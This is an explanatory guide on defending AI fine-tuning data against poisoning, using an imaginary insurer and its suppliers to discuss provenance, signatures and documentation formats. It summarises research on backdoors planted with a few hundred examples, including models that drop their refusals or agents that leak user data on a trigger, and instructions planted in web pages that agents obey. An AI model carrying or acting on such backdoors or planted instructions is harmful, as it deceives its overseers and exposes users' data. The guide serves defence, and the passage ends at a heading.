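# Protecting AI training and fine-tuning data from poisoning: vetting sources, keeping a trusted-source catalogue and contracting with suppliers

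## How poisoned data reaches a model and where it can be stopped

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can affect any organisation that builds an AI system from examples other people wrote, collected or labelled. The attacker doesn't need access to the organisation's computers, because a planted example can arrive through a web page, a freelance labeller or a supplier's server. Preventing poisoning takes computer security, but it may depend more on knowing where data comes from and who has handled it.

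### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of the text that comes next. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares its prediction with the text that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that text more likely, then repeats this with the next example. The model's rules come from these examples rather than from a programmer, and nothing in the training procedure itself distinguishes an honest example from a planted one. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and partner agencies, warns that models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

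Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses mostly text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), following a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically questions paired with good answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes pretraining data as large in quantity and low in quality, and fine-tuning data as the reverse.

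Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in who can interfere with the data. Anyone who can publish a web page could contribute to pretraining data. A fine-tuning dataset has far fewer contributors, most of them working under some agreement, and each one supplies a larger share of the examples. Outside contractors often provide this data, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them. Most buyers of data are in this situation, but Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of such an attack less than they have studied poisoning through the web.

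An imaginary insurer in that situation wants an assistant that reads claims and drafts replies. It obtains a pretrained model from an outside developer and fine-tunes it on 100,000 examples from five suppliers. Each example pairs a claim with the reply a competent claims handler would give.

### Three aims, and two things that resemble poisoning

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. An attacker could do this to the insurer's assistant by planting wrong answers across all kinds of claim. Wang and Luan (2026), in their survey of attacks and defences, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that even this can be hard to spot, since each poisoned example may look statistically like the clean examples around it while the whole collection degrades the model.

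A targeted error affects only a few cases that the attacker chooses, such as claims involving one repair firm, while the assistant handles everything else properly. NIST calls attacks that aim for such errors "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, the trigger being the word, phrase or other feature that activates it. The insurer's assistant might treat every claim with suitable care except those containing a certain odd phrase, which it recommends for payment. This attacker has to reach the system twice, once to plant the examples and again to submit the trigger. For many systems the second step would be an obstacle. It isn't one for an insurer, because any policyholder can send in a claim and write what they like in it. (The line between targeted errors and backdoors is less clean in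 language models than these definitions suggest: one of NIST's own examples of targeted poisoning involves a trigger word.)

Poor data does similar damage without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from seven other countries, lists low-quality or biased data as a separate risk and marks it "not an intentional attack". Wang and Luan likewise report research in which seemingly harmless but badly curated data weakened a model's safety training about as much as hostile data did. A buyer who finds a wrong answer in a file usually can't tell whether it is a mistake or an attack. Careless labellers tend to make errors in many directions. An attacker's errors all push the same way, but so do those of a labeller who has misunderstood the instructions. The cause matters when the buyer decides whether to ask for a correction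 or start an investigation.

Model poisoning is a related attack that tampers with the model itself. The attacker alters the parameters or offers a maliciously built model for download, so a buyer can be affected even if its own training data is clean. The insurer is exposed to this through its base model. *Malice in Agentland (2025)*, a study of backdoors in AI agents, treats an already backdoored base model as an entry point separate from poisoned fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove the backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly when they continued pretraining on clean data, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean data may help, but the insurer can't count on its 100,000 examples to remove a backdoor that came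 with the base model.

It is uncertain how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST documents attacks on three systems: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; Gmail's spam filter, which attackers targeted in campaigns; and the VirusTotal scanning service, to which someone submitted misleading malware samples. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and none of the attacks involved a purchased dataset. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names none of them.

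### Why a good test score proves little

In an ordinary performance test, a developer holds some examples back from training, runs the finished model on them and counts the right answers. Suppose the insurer holds back 2,000 claims and none contains the trigger. A clean model and a backdoored one may both score 95 per cent, because they do the same thing on those claims.

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to behave normally and keep its abilities when the trigger is absent, and they measured how close their own attacks came to this. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They then tested it on requests with the trigger, without it, and with a similar phrase. With enough poisoned examples, the model complied when the trigger was present and still refused in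 nearly all other cases, including those with the similar phrase, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably have noticed nothing.

The test can even help the attacker. If the insurer takes its 2,000 test claims from the same deliveries as its training examples, some may carry the trigger and the attacker's preferred answer. The scoring program then counts that answer as correct, so the backdoor raises the model's score. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that comparison against a reference dataset is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference too.

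Monitoring a model in service can also miss backdoors. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that a gradual decline in performance suggests real-world data has drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. This is sensible for general degradation, but a backdoor produces neither pattern until somebody uses it, and a fraudster who uses it on four claims a month will hardly change the model's average performance.

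### The path of one example

One example begins with a tenant who reports water coming through the ceiling and encloses a plumber's invoice. The right reply asks for photographs before any payment.

The claim's author may be a freelancer who invents it to order, a real policyholder, or a stranger on a public forum, and any of them can write it with a hidden purpose. Developers also train models on text that no person wrote, such as recordings of AI agents at work. *Malice in Agentland* considers an attacker who never touches the recordings but plants material in the environment where the agent operates, so that it ends up in the recordings.

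A collector then gathers the claim along with thousands of others and decides what to keep. An employee of the collector can slip in extra items. The collector may also store only a web address and fetch the text when someone needs it, but the site can change owners in the meantime. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, describes this weakness of large web datasets.

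The labeller then writes or approves the reply, and can change "ask for photographs" to "pay" in a few seconds. A second labeller might well catch the change, but NIST also describes clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct and the manipulation is in the input. These attacks typically need more planted examples, but checking only whether the answers are correct won't catch them.

The supplier merges batches from several labelling teams, removes duplicates, converts formats and may have another model write extra variants. Someone on its staff, or an intruder in its systems, can add or rewrite examples at this point, and a labeller is unlikely to ever see the result. The finished file then goes to a hosting site. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of a university that offers datasets for download. The university may have made the datasets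 itself, or it may host them for others who might be able to upload whatever they want, and its reputation doesn't show which is the case.

The insurer, as the buyer, handles the data last. Its engineers copy, trim and store the file, and any of them could alter it. Under the NSA guidance, organisations should protect data against insiders as well as outside intruders from the moment they take it in. Including the insurer, six parties have a chance to change the tenant's claim, and the insurer may have a contract with only one of the other five.

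### Unchanged data and clean data

A hash is one of two standard tools for protecting a file on its way from one party to the next. It is a short code that a program computes from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whether the file holds one claim or 60,000, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. The supplier computes and publishes the hash. The insurer downloads the file, computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, the insurer has the file the supplier hashed.

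This works only if the published hash is genuine. An intruder who replaces the file on the hosting site can also replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, provided the buyer has the right public key and nobody else has obtained the supplier's secret key. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original version and having anyone who revises it sign the revision.

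Neither tool checks whether the contents were honest in the first place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says verification of this kind "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover changes made before publication. If a dishonest labeller changed the reply to the tenant's claim in March and the supplier signed the file in April, the signature is valid and every later check of it passes. The following applies to a supplier that signs the finished file.

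| Where someone alters the example | Does checking the supplier's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Author, collector or labeller | No, the change came before the signature |
| Supplier, before signing | No |
| Hosting site | Yes |
| Insurer's own storage | Yes, if the insurer checks again just before training |

Signing data earlier would protect more of its path to the model. If the labelling team signed each batch, later unauthorised changes at the supplier would be detectable, although a dishonest labeller could still sign false labels. Provenance records extend this tracking back to the data's origin, showing where it came from and what people did to it along the way. The NSA guidance recommends keeping these records in a signed log that allows entries to be added but not removed. Such a log helps investigators trace a bad example to its batch and the person responsible, but it doesn't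 ensure that the data is correct. The guidance quotes a similar caution that content credentials, which are signed provenance records attached to media files, don't on their own allow anyone to determine whether the content is true.

A buyer can therefore have excellent conventional security and still train on poisoned data. Sherman reaches this conclusion after comparing the risks to AI data with established security practice. He finds that many of the risks are ordinary data risks that existing practice could reduce. But access controls and encryption do not adequately address poisoned training data, which calls for ways to filter out bad examples. Filtering also has limits, since detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult", according to NIST.

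### The insurer's starting position

Supplier A provides 60,000 of the insurer's examples, B 20,000, C 12,000, D 6,000 and E 2,000. The insurer knows these figures, the suppliers' names and what it paid. It does not know who wrote the claims, who labelled them or whether any two suppliers bought from the same upstream source. An upstream source is a person, website, dataset or model from which a supplier obtained its data.

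Dividing the effort among sources in proportion to their size, with most of it on A and almost none on E, may be a mistake. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. In their main pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough. E has 2,000 examples, so it could hold enough poisoned ones for an attack.

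The insurer has five measures available, and they fail in different places:

- A dataset inventory, the list of every dataset it holds or uses, lets the insurer find the models that a bad delivery has touched, but a complete list can be full of poisoned data.
- By vetting a supplier the insurer can learn how that company recruits labellers, checks their work and protects its systems, though not what one dishonest labeller will do next month.
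- Testing a delivery can catch planted examples that stand out from the rest; a clean result doesn't prove there are none, and NIST reports that such screening works less well against stealthy attacks than against those that take up a large part of the data.
- A trusted-source catalogue, the list of sources and dataset versions approved for training, keeps unapproved files out if the training system enforces it, and is only as good as the checks behind each approval.
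- With a contract the insurer can require a supplier to disclose its sources, report incidents and pay for losses, but no clause will take a backdoor out of a model.

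## How few poisoned examples are enough

Souly and colleagues poisoned a model trained on 260 billion tokens with 250 planted documents. Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe because the attacker's work would grow with the dataset. An earlier pretraining study that Souly and colleagues cite gave its attacker 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

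### 72 models and three doses

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of training text in the usual proportion to model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

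The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. It isn't much use to a fraudster, but the researchers could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is very high for gibberish. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, no attack succeeded. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the researchers tested no number in between.

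The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it.

To check that the result wasn't peculiar to gibberish, the researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, a training program handles examples in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, and when poisoned examples made up a large part of a batch, the attack required more of them. Souly and colleagues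 suspect the model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This would rarely affect an attacker who hides a few examples in a large collection.

### Fine-tuning may take fewer

The insurer starts from a finished model, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to its case. For the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that switched off refusals, Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples was again what mattered. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service to switch into German. The attack passed 80 per cent success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. (They ran most doses only once at the largest size, because of the cost.)

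*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), a preprint from the company hydrox.ai, reports a similar threshold, near 50 poisoned examples, for a different planted behaviour. The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The paper assumes the attacker is a contractor, a labeller or a dataset provider, which is the insurer's situation.

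These numbers depend on how the model is trained. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, made a large difference. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth in one set of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. A buyer could choose a low rate, but the model would then learn the honest examples more slowly too. In their fine-tuning runs, the model saw each example only once, whereas developers often go through a small dataset several times. That repetition might lower the number of poisoned examples needed, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

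The study by Souly and colleagues has larger gaps. They planted simple behaviours and leave open whether complicated ones need more examples. Their largest pretrained model, at 13 billion parameters, is many times smaller than the largest openly available ones. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, because the models they poisoned in pretraining didn't go through the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they imitated that stage on a small scale, the Pythia backdoor nearly disappeared. They cite other work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models, and call the evidence inconclusive.

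This is less reassuring for the insurer than for the developer of its base model. The insurer's own fine-tuning is the last stage, so the model goes into service with whatever the insurer's suppliers have planted. The experiments don't account for the difficulty of getting poisoned examples through a supplier.

### Agents that leak data

*Malice in Agentland* covers a behaviour closer to what a real attacker might want. The researchers planted a backdoor that made AI agents, which are models that act through tools or a web browser, send a user's details to an outside server. They used two standard sets of test tasks, one in which the agent handles a shop's customer service by calling software tools and one in which it navigates websites. The attacker could introduce the backdoor by supplying fine-tuning data, by publishing a base model that already contains it, or by planting instructions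 on a web page or in a tool's output, so that another agent obeys them while its work is being recorded as training data.

Poisoning through a supplier took few examples. In the customer-service setting, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1 per cent of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97 per cent. Because 20 more examples made that much difference, a buyer can't take much comfort from a number just below the level that works. In the web setting, with about 45,000 clean examples, 225 was the smallest number with any effect and 454 gave a 99 per cent success rate. These numbers are higher than the 50 to 90 in Souly's fine-tuning runs, but still in the low hundreds.

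Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion. This extends the evidence to models larger than Souly's 13 billion parameters, although only for fine-tuning.

The type of trigger mattered more than the size of the model. In the web setting, with the same share of poisoned data, a trigger that read like ordinary text worked 98 per cent of the time, while a random string of characters worked 8 per cent of the time. A defender who looks only for strange strings would miss the more effective kind of trigger.

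To test a backdoored base model, the researchers fine-tuned an already poisoned model on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the customer-service backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time and the web backdoor worked every time. But they had poisoned these models very heavily, at rates of 50 and 25 per cent, and a model that had seen only 100 planted examples might lose the backdoor sooner. A separate test used a more lightly poisoned model, with 200 planted examples, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each completed task. The agent's success rate on its real tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. An agent that leaks the customer's address and then completes the order still earns the reward, so this training does not discourage the leak.

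Planted instructions worked too. Two hundred contaminated recordings out of 4,000 led to leaks in every customer-service task, and 1,242 out of 54,000 led to leaks in 92 per cent of web tasks. The contaminated web recordings had passed two rounds of checks by other models before training. Part of the effect predated training, since the untrained agents obeyed the same instructions 17 per cent of the time in customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of the time in web tasks.

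The researchers then ran four ready-made guardrail models, which companies use to flag harmful text, over the training data. On the directly poisoned data, each model caught less than 8 per cent of the bad examples. The model that caught the most also flagged more than half of the harmless customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and card details. Insurance claims are full of such details, so an insurer could expect many false alarms too.

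One guardrail did much better on the web recordings that contained planted instructions, catching 69 per cent with no false alarms. It would still have missed more than 370 poisoned recordings. The researchers consider that enough for an attack because they first saw an effect at 225. But near-certain success took 454, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. In the customer-service data, the strictest guardrail missed 158 of the 200 poisoned examples, well above the 100 that had been enough. Guardrails are designed to detect openly harmful text, and tests designed to find poison may do better.

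### Whether clean data can outnumber poison

In May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published, the NSA guidance recommended adding more clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but only if the poisoned examples were few. Its only source for this advice is a page of the AI Exchange, a reference from the Open Web Application Security Project.

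For backdoors this advice looks weak. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to their Llama results, with n for the number of examples in the dataset and p for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^p))

As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, and any number raised to a power close to zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset hardly matters. By this equation, if the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs between three and four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it agrees with the pattern in the experiments.

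A likely reason is that ordinary clean examples don't contradict the planted ones. If the insurer's trigger is an odd phrase, the model can't learn how to handle it from 90,000 honest claims that lack it. With a plain falsehood, however, fifty correct statements of a policy's excess directly contradict one wrong statement, so outnumbering it could well work. The NSA guidance gives this advice under the heading of inaccurate information, where it makes more sense than as a defence against backdoors.

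Clean data can also help if it comes later. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The customer-service backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* survived later clean training, but that experiment used a twentieth as much clean data or less, after much heavier initial poisoning, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the pretraining experiments, the backdoor faded slowly. The poisoned model had at first sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the backdoor itself lasted longer, so a tester became less likely to find it by chance.

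Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour worked far faster. About 100 of them cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. But someone has to know what the behaviour is before writing them, so they are more useful after a discovery than before one. The slower method needs 100,000 further examples that the insurer already knows to be clean, and if the insurer had those, it would have little need for the five suppliers.

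### How often it happens to organisations

Laboratory tests of how many poisoned examples an attack needs don't show how many people are attempting one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives two grounds for its claim that poisoning is already happening. The first is "joint reporting on AI data security", probably the NSA guidance, which the Australian agency helped to write. That guidance describes the poisoning of web-scale datasets as a viable threat but doesn't identify any victims. The second is research from 2025 that the agency doesn't name.

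The most likely candidate for that research is a survey published on 17 September 2025, a month before the Australian guide first appeared. The only evidence for the connection is that the date and subject match. IO (2025), a company that sells compliance software and was formerly called ISMS.online, reported that 26 per cent of surveyed organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Between 23 July and 7 August, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 people who work in information security. According to ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025), 2,000 of them were in the UK and 1,001 in the US. If each worked for a different organisation, about 780 organisations had been affected.

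The sample is large enough, but respondents may not have known whether their organisations' data had been poisoned. The incidents were self-reported, and IO's announcement doesn't mention any check that they took place. It defines poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but doesn't include the wording of the survey question. Only an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model can suffer such an attack directly, and the announcement doesn't include the number that did. A manager might well have answered yes because a purchased chatbot had behaved oddly.

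People also use the word "poisoning" loosely. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants favour their brands. The companies hid instructions behind summary buttons to influence what an assistant remembers. This didn't alter anyone's training data, but a respondent could easily have counted it as poisoning.

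Other answers raise doubts about how well the survey measures change. IO reports that 79 per cent of organisations used AI, machine learning or blockchain for security, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. A different sample or different wording may explain as much of that jump as any real change does. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that people had until then thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread, and reports that 86 per cent of respondents felt prepared for them. That share is high for a group in which a quarter had supposedly just suffered one.

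The survey could also undercount poisoning, because a successful backdoor stays hidden and its victims would answer no. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35 per cent of respondents couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack. Attacks carried out with AI tend to leave more traces than a few altered training examples.

The 26 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of how common poisoning is, and the true rate could be higher or lower. It shows that several hundred security managers believe, or at least told a pollster, that it has happened to them. The three attacks that NIST documents are better evidence, but not about purchased data. The insurer cannot reliably estimate the chance that one of its suppliers has been infiltrated, but it can work out how much opportunity each supplier would give an attacker.

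### The insurer's dose

The table uses two doses of poisoned examples, 250 and 90. In pretraining, 250 documents were enough for an attack to work, and an attacker would probably need fewer here. The dose of 90 is the top of the range in which the GPT-3.5 Turbo attack passed 80 per cent success. Nobody has tested either dose on a claims assistant.

| Supplier | Examples delivered | 250 poisoned examples as a share | 90 poisoned examples as a share |
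|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| B | 20,000 | 1.25% | 0.45% |
| C | 12,000 | 2.1% | 0.75% |
| D | 6,000 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| E | 2,000 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| All five | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.09% |

Even at supplier E, a single labeller who completes 45 replies a day could write 90 poisoned ones in two days, which is enough to do all of the damage.

Poisoned examples are easier to hide in supplier A's larger delivery. If an attacker planted 250 in E's delivery, a reviewer who read 200 examples picked at random would come across about 25 of them. With the same 250 in A's delivery, a reviewer reading a sample of that size would on average come across fewer than one, and would still have to recognise it. Small deliveries are easier to check thoroughly, and the insurer could read all of E's.

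Quality targets expressed as percentages make A's position worse. A buyer that accepts any delivery with at least 99 per cent correct answers allows up to 600 wrong answers from A but only 20 from E. An attacker could insert 250 poisoned examples into A's delivery, or even twice that many, without A missing the target.

The attacker doesn't have to choose one supplier either. The experiments concern the total number of poisoned examples in the training set, wherever they came from. If all five suppliers bought material from the same upstream source, an attacker could use it to get 50 poisoned examples into each delivery, or 250 in total. The 50 would make up 0.08 per cent of A's delivery and 2.5 per cent of E's. If the insurer checked the five deliveries separately, it might mistake each small cluster for careless labelling.

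## Listing every dataset and tracing its origin

The insurer's records don't show whether its five suppliers share an upstream source. To find out, it needs a dataset inventory. The inventory should include unapproved datasets, because staff will have to find every copy when a dataset turns out to be bad.

### Four searches

Staff can look for datasets in storage, training code, purchase records and model documentation. A scan of servers and cloud storage finds files but doesn't show which ones trained a model. The training code does, because it has to load its data from somewhere. An engineer can list each file path and web address in the code and its settings, then check the logs of past runs in case somebody has since changed the code or settings. Purchase records show sources of data that never arrived as a dataset, such as a labelling firm or a model that staff subscribed to and used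 for writing examples. Model documentation is the only place to look for data that the insurer never held, mainly the data that the developer of its base model used.

The most useful finds are often disagreements between two searches. Suppose the storage scan finds supplier A's signed delivery, while the training code opens a file with a similar name in an engineer's own folder. Both contain 60,000 examples, but their hashes differ. The engineer remembers reformatting the dates. If she kept the reformatting script, a colleague can run it on A's original and check whether the result's hash matches her copy's. Otherwise the colleague has to compare the two files example by example and account for every other difference. The NSA guidance recommends storing a permanently altered item as a new entry with the changes documented, which would have avoided the confusion.

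Every dataset needs an owner, one employee rather than a shared mailbox, who keeps its record current and answers questions about it. The owner should know how the data gets into training. The manager who signed the purchase order may not know this.

The inventory must also link each version of a dataset to the models trained on it. Names are unreliable for this, as the engineer's copy shows, but hashes work well. Before each run, the training program can hash every file it is about to open and log the hashes beside the new model's name. For data kept in a signed database, the NSA guidance also recommends checking the database's certificate before each run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, which would be a good place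 to record these links.

Some links have to run from one model to another. If the insurer later fine-tunes its general assistant to handle motor claims, the new model inherits whatever the old one learned from A's 60,000 examples, but its own training log won't list them. Anyone tracing which models a bad dataset has affected has to follow these links too.

### Data that is easy to miss

An insurer may buy claims from one firm and pay another to write the replies. Engineers then merge the two into one file, which usually keeps the first firm's name. If someone at the second firm has changed a reply from "ask for photographs" to "pay", investigators will start with the firm that supplied the claims. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to identify subcontractors as well as suppliers. In this case, the insurer needs a separate entry for the replies that records who wrote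 them and when.

Examples written by another model need an entry for that model, with its version, the instructions it received and the examples it started from. Such data has at least two upstream sources, the model and the starting examples, and an attacker might have tampered with either, yet people often record it only as "synthetic". The contaminated recordings in *Malice in Agentland* were written by a model in this way.

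User feedback is often overlooked because nobody buys it. Claims handlers correct the assistant's drafts, the software saves the corrections, and months later an engineer uses them for more fine-tuning. The NSA guidance recommends handling feedback to the same security standards as training data and verifying it again each time it enters the model. The inventory should record who can submit feedback, because corrections from forty employees who log in under their own names are a much smaller risk than ratings from anyone with a policy number.

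A purchased model was shaped by training data that the buyer will probably never see. The NSA guidance says the model's developer should give assurances about the sources it used and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a developer that never checked for compromised data could honestly sign it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests choosing models whose documentation lists their training data sources and known limitations. The insurer can at least record the base model's exact version and hash, along with what its developer has disclosed, and write "unknown" for the rest.

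Test data belongs in the inventory as well. Sherman lists it as one of seven separate components, alongside training data, models and the software interfaces around them. If the insurer's 2,000 test claims came from the suppliers' deliveries, the record should identify which deliveries.

Copies made by individual teams are the hardest to find, because a hash search finds only exact copies. Near-duplicate matching also finds texts that are almost the same. The NSA guidance recommends it because repeated examples can make a model worse, but it could also help detect when suppliers share a source. If 3,000 of C's claims reappear almost word for word in D's delivery, then either one bought from the other or both bought from a third party. Matching won't expose a source that sold each supplier different examples, so the insurer still has to ask suppliers where their data came from.

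### How a provenance record works

*PROV DM*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. An entity is the data at one stage, and an activity is something that happened to it. The standard calls the person or software responsible an agent.

The text of the tenant's claim about the leaking ceiling would be the first entity, recorded with the freelancer who wrote it and the date. The claim with its reply is a second entity, and the record shows that it derives from the first, that a labelling activity generated it, and that it is attributed to labeller 48. The supplier's merged file is a third. An investigator who finds a bad reply can follow the links back to labeller 48, then forward to everything else that person labelled. With only the finished file, the investigator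 would have to treat all 60,000 examples as suspect.

For poisoning, the record has to show who could write to the data, when, and how anyone altered it. An attribution would not normally list everyone with access as an agent. It would usually leave out an intruder, or an administrator at the supplier who had the password to the folder but took no part in the work. The insurer therefore needs to ask for a list of who had permission to change the data at each stage, which ordinary dataset documentation may not contain.

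### What the documentation formats record

Datasheets for datasets are questionnaires that the maker of a dataset fills in. *Croissant* (2024), which introduced a newer format, lists them with data statements and data cards among the documents that researchers proposed for making a dataset's creation transparent. Typical questions, such as those in a template in mlr3fairness, a software package for examining models for bias, cover how the maker acquired each item, whether people reported the information or a model guessed it, what collection procedures the maker used, and whether anyone verified the results. These are good questions for a buyer worried about poisoning, but the answers are prose about the dataset as a whole. An answer such as "contractors wrote the claims on our platform" may be true without identifying which contractor wrote a particular claim.

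Croissant is a format for dataset records that software can read. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published version 1.1 on 29 January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires every record to include a name, description, licence, web address, creator and publication date. The format also allows much finer detail, using a vocabulary from the same W3C family as *PROV DM*. A record can link a dataset to its source, attribute a column of labels to a particular version of a labelling program, or identify the annotator of each label. One example includes the annotator's age and gender, but the insurer needs only a code that the supplier alone can match to a person.

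MLCommons recommends provenance and strongly recommends hashes for datasets with version numbers, but it requires neither. When it announced version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) said the provenance feature enables chain-of-custody checks and audits, but the specification leaves it to whoever uses the file to interpret entries from outside vocabularies, including the provenance ones. A training program could therefore load a Croissant dataset without checking its provenance, unless an engineer adds that check.

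Some datasets described in Croissant are "live", meaning they keep growing after publication. For these, MLCommons recommends omitting the hash of any file that will still change, and keeping the same version number when new data arrives but the structure stays the same. As a result, two people who download the same version a week apart may have different data. A buyer worried about poisoning can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy and computing its own hash.

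A bill of materials lists the parts in a product, including those from other companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require and maintain one for AI systems. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began with lists of software components and now has a profile for datasets. According to SPDX's *Dataset* page for version 3.0.1, the profile covers a dataset's preparation, characteristics and access methods. The two conformance rules it adds to those of the wider format both concern licences, so a supplier could satisfy both without naming anyone who handled the data. The record must give the licence that the supplier declared and the one that the record's author concluded actually applies.

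SPDX 3.1, whose first release candidate went out for review in January 2026, may make fuller records easier to write. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the dataset profile has changed and that a record can express 76 types of relationship, up from 59. The added types give suppliers who choose to use them more ways to show where a dataset came from. Buyers who receive a bill of materials in CycloneDX, another common format, should look for the same information.

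| Format | Who could write to the data | When | How anyone altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Prose, as full as the author makes it | Prose | Prose, including collection procedures and checks |
| Croissant 1.1 | Creator required; individual labellers optional | Publication date required; dates of creation and last change recommended | Links to source data and processing steps recommended |
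| SPDX 3.0.1 dataset profile | Not covered by the profile's two added rules | Not covered by those rules | Can describe preparation, but those rules don't require it |

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, designed its standards specifically to track data provenance. A committee at the standards body OASIS is now building on the Alliance's version 1.0.0. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes a standard way to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. The document was a draft, dated 7 May 2026 and open for comments until 12 June, so a buyer should confirm the current version before asking suppliers to use it.

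The required entries in Croissant and the SPDX profile mostly cover what the dataset is, who published it and what a user may do with it. The insurer can use either format, but it must specify which optional entries it wants. For A's data, these would include a hash for every file, a code identifying the labeller of every reply and a link from every derived example to its original.

### How far to trust a published record

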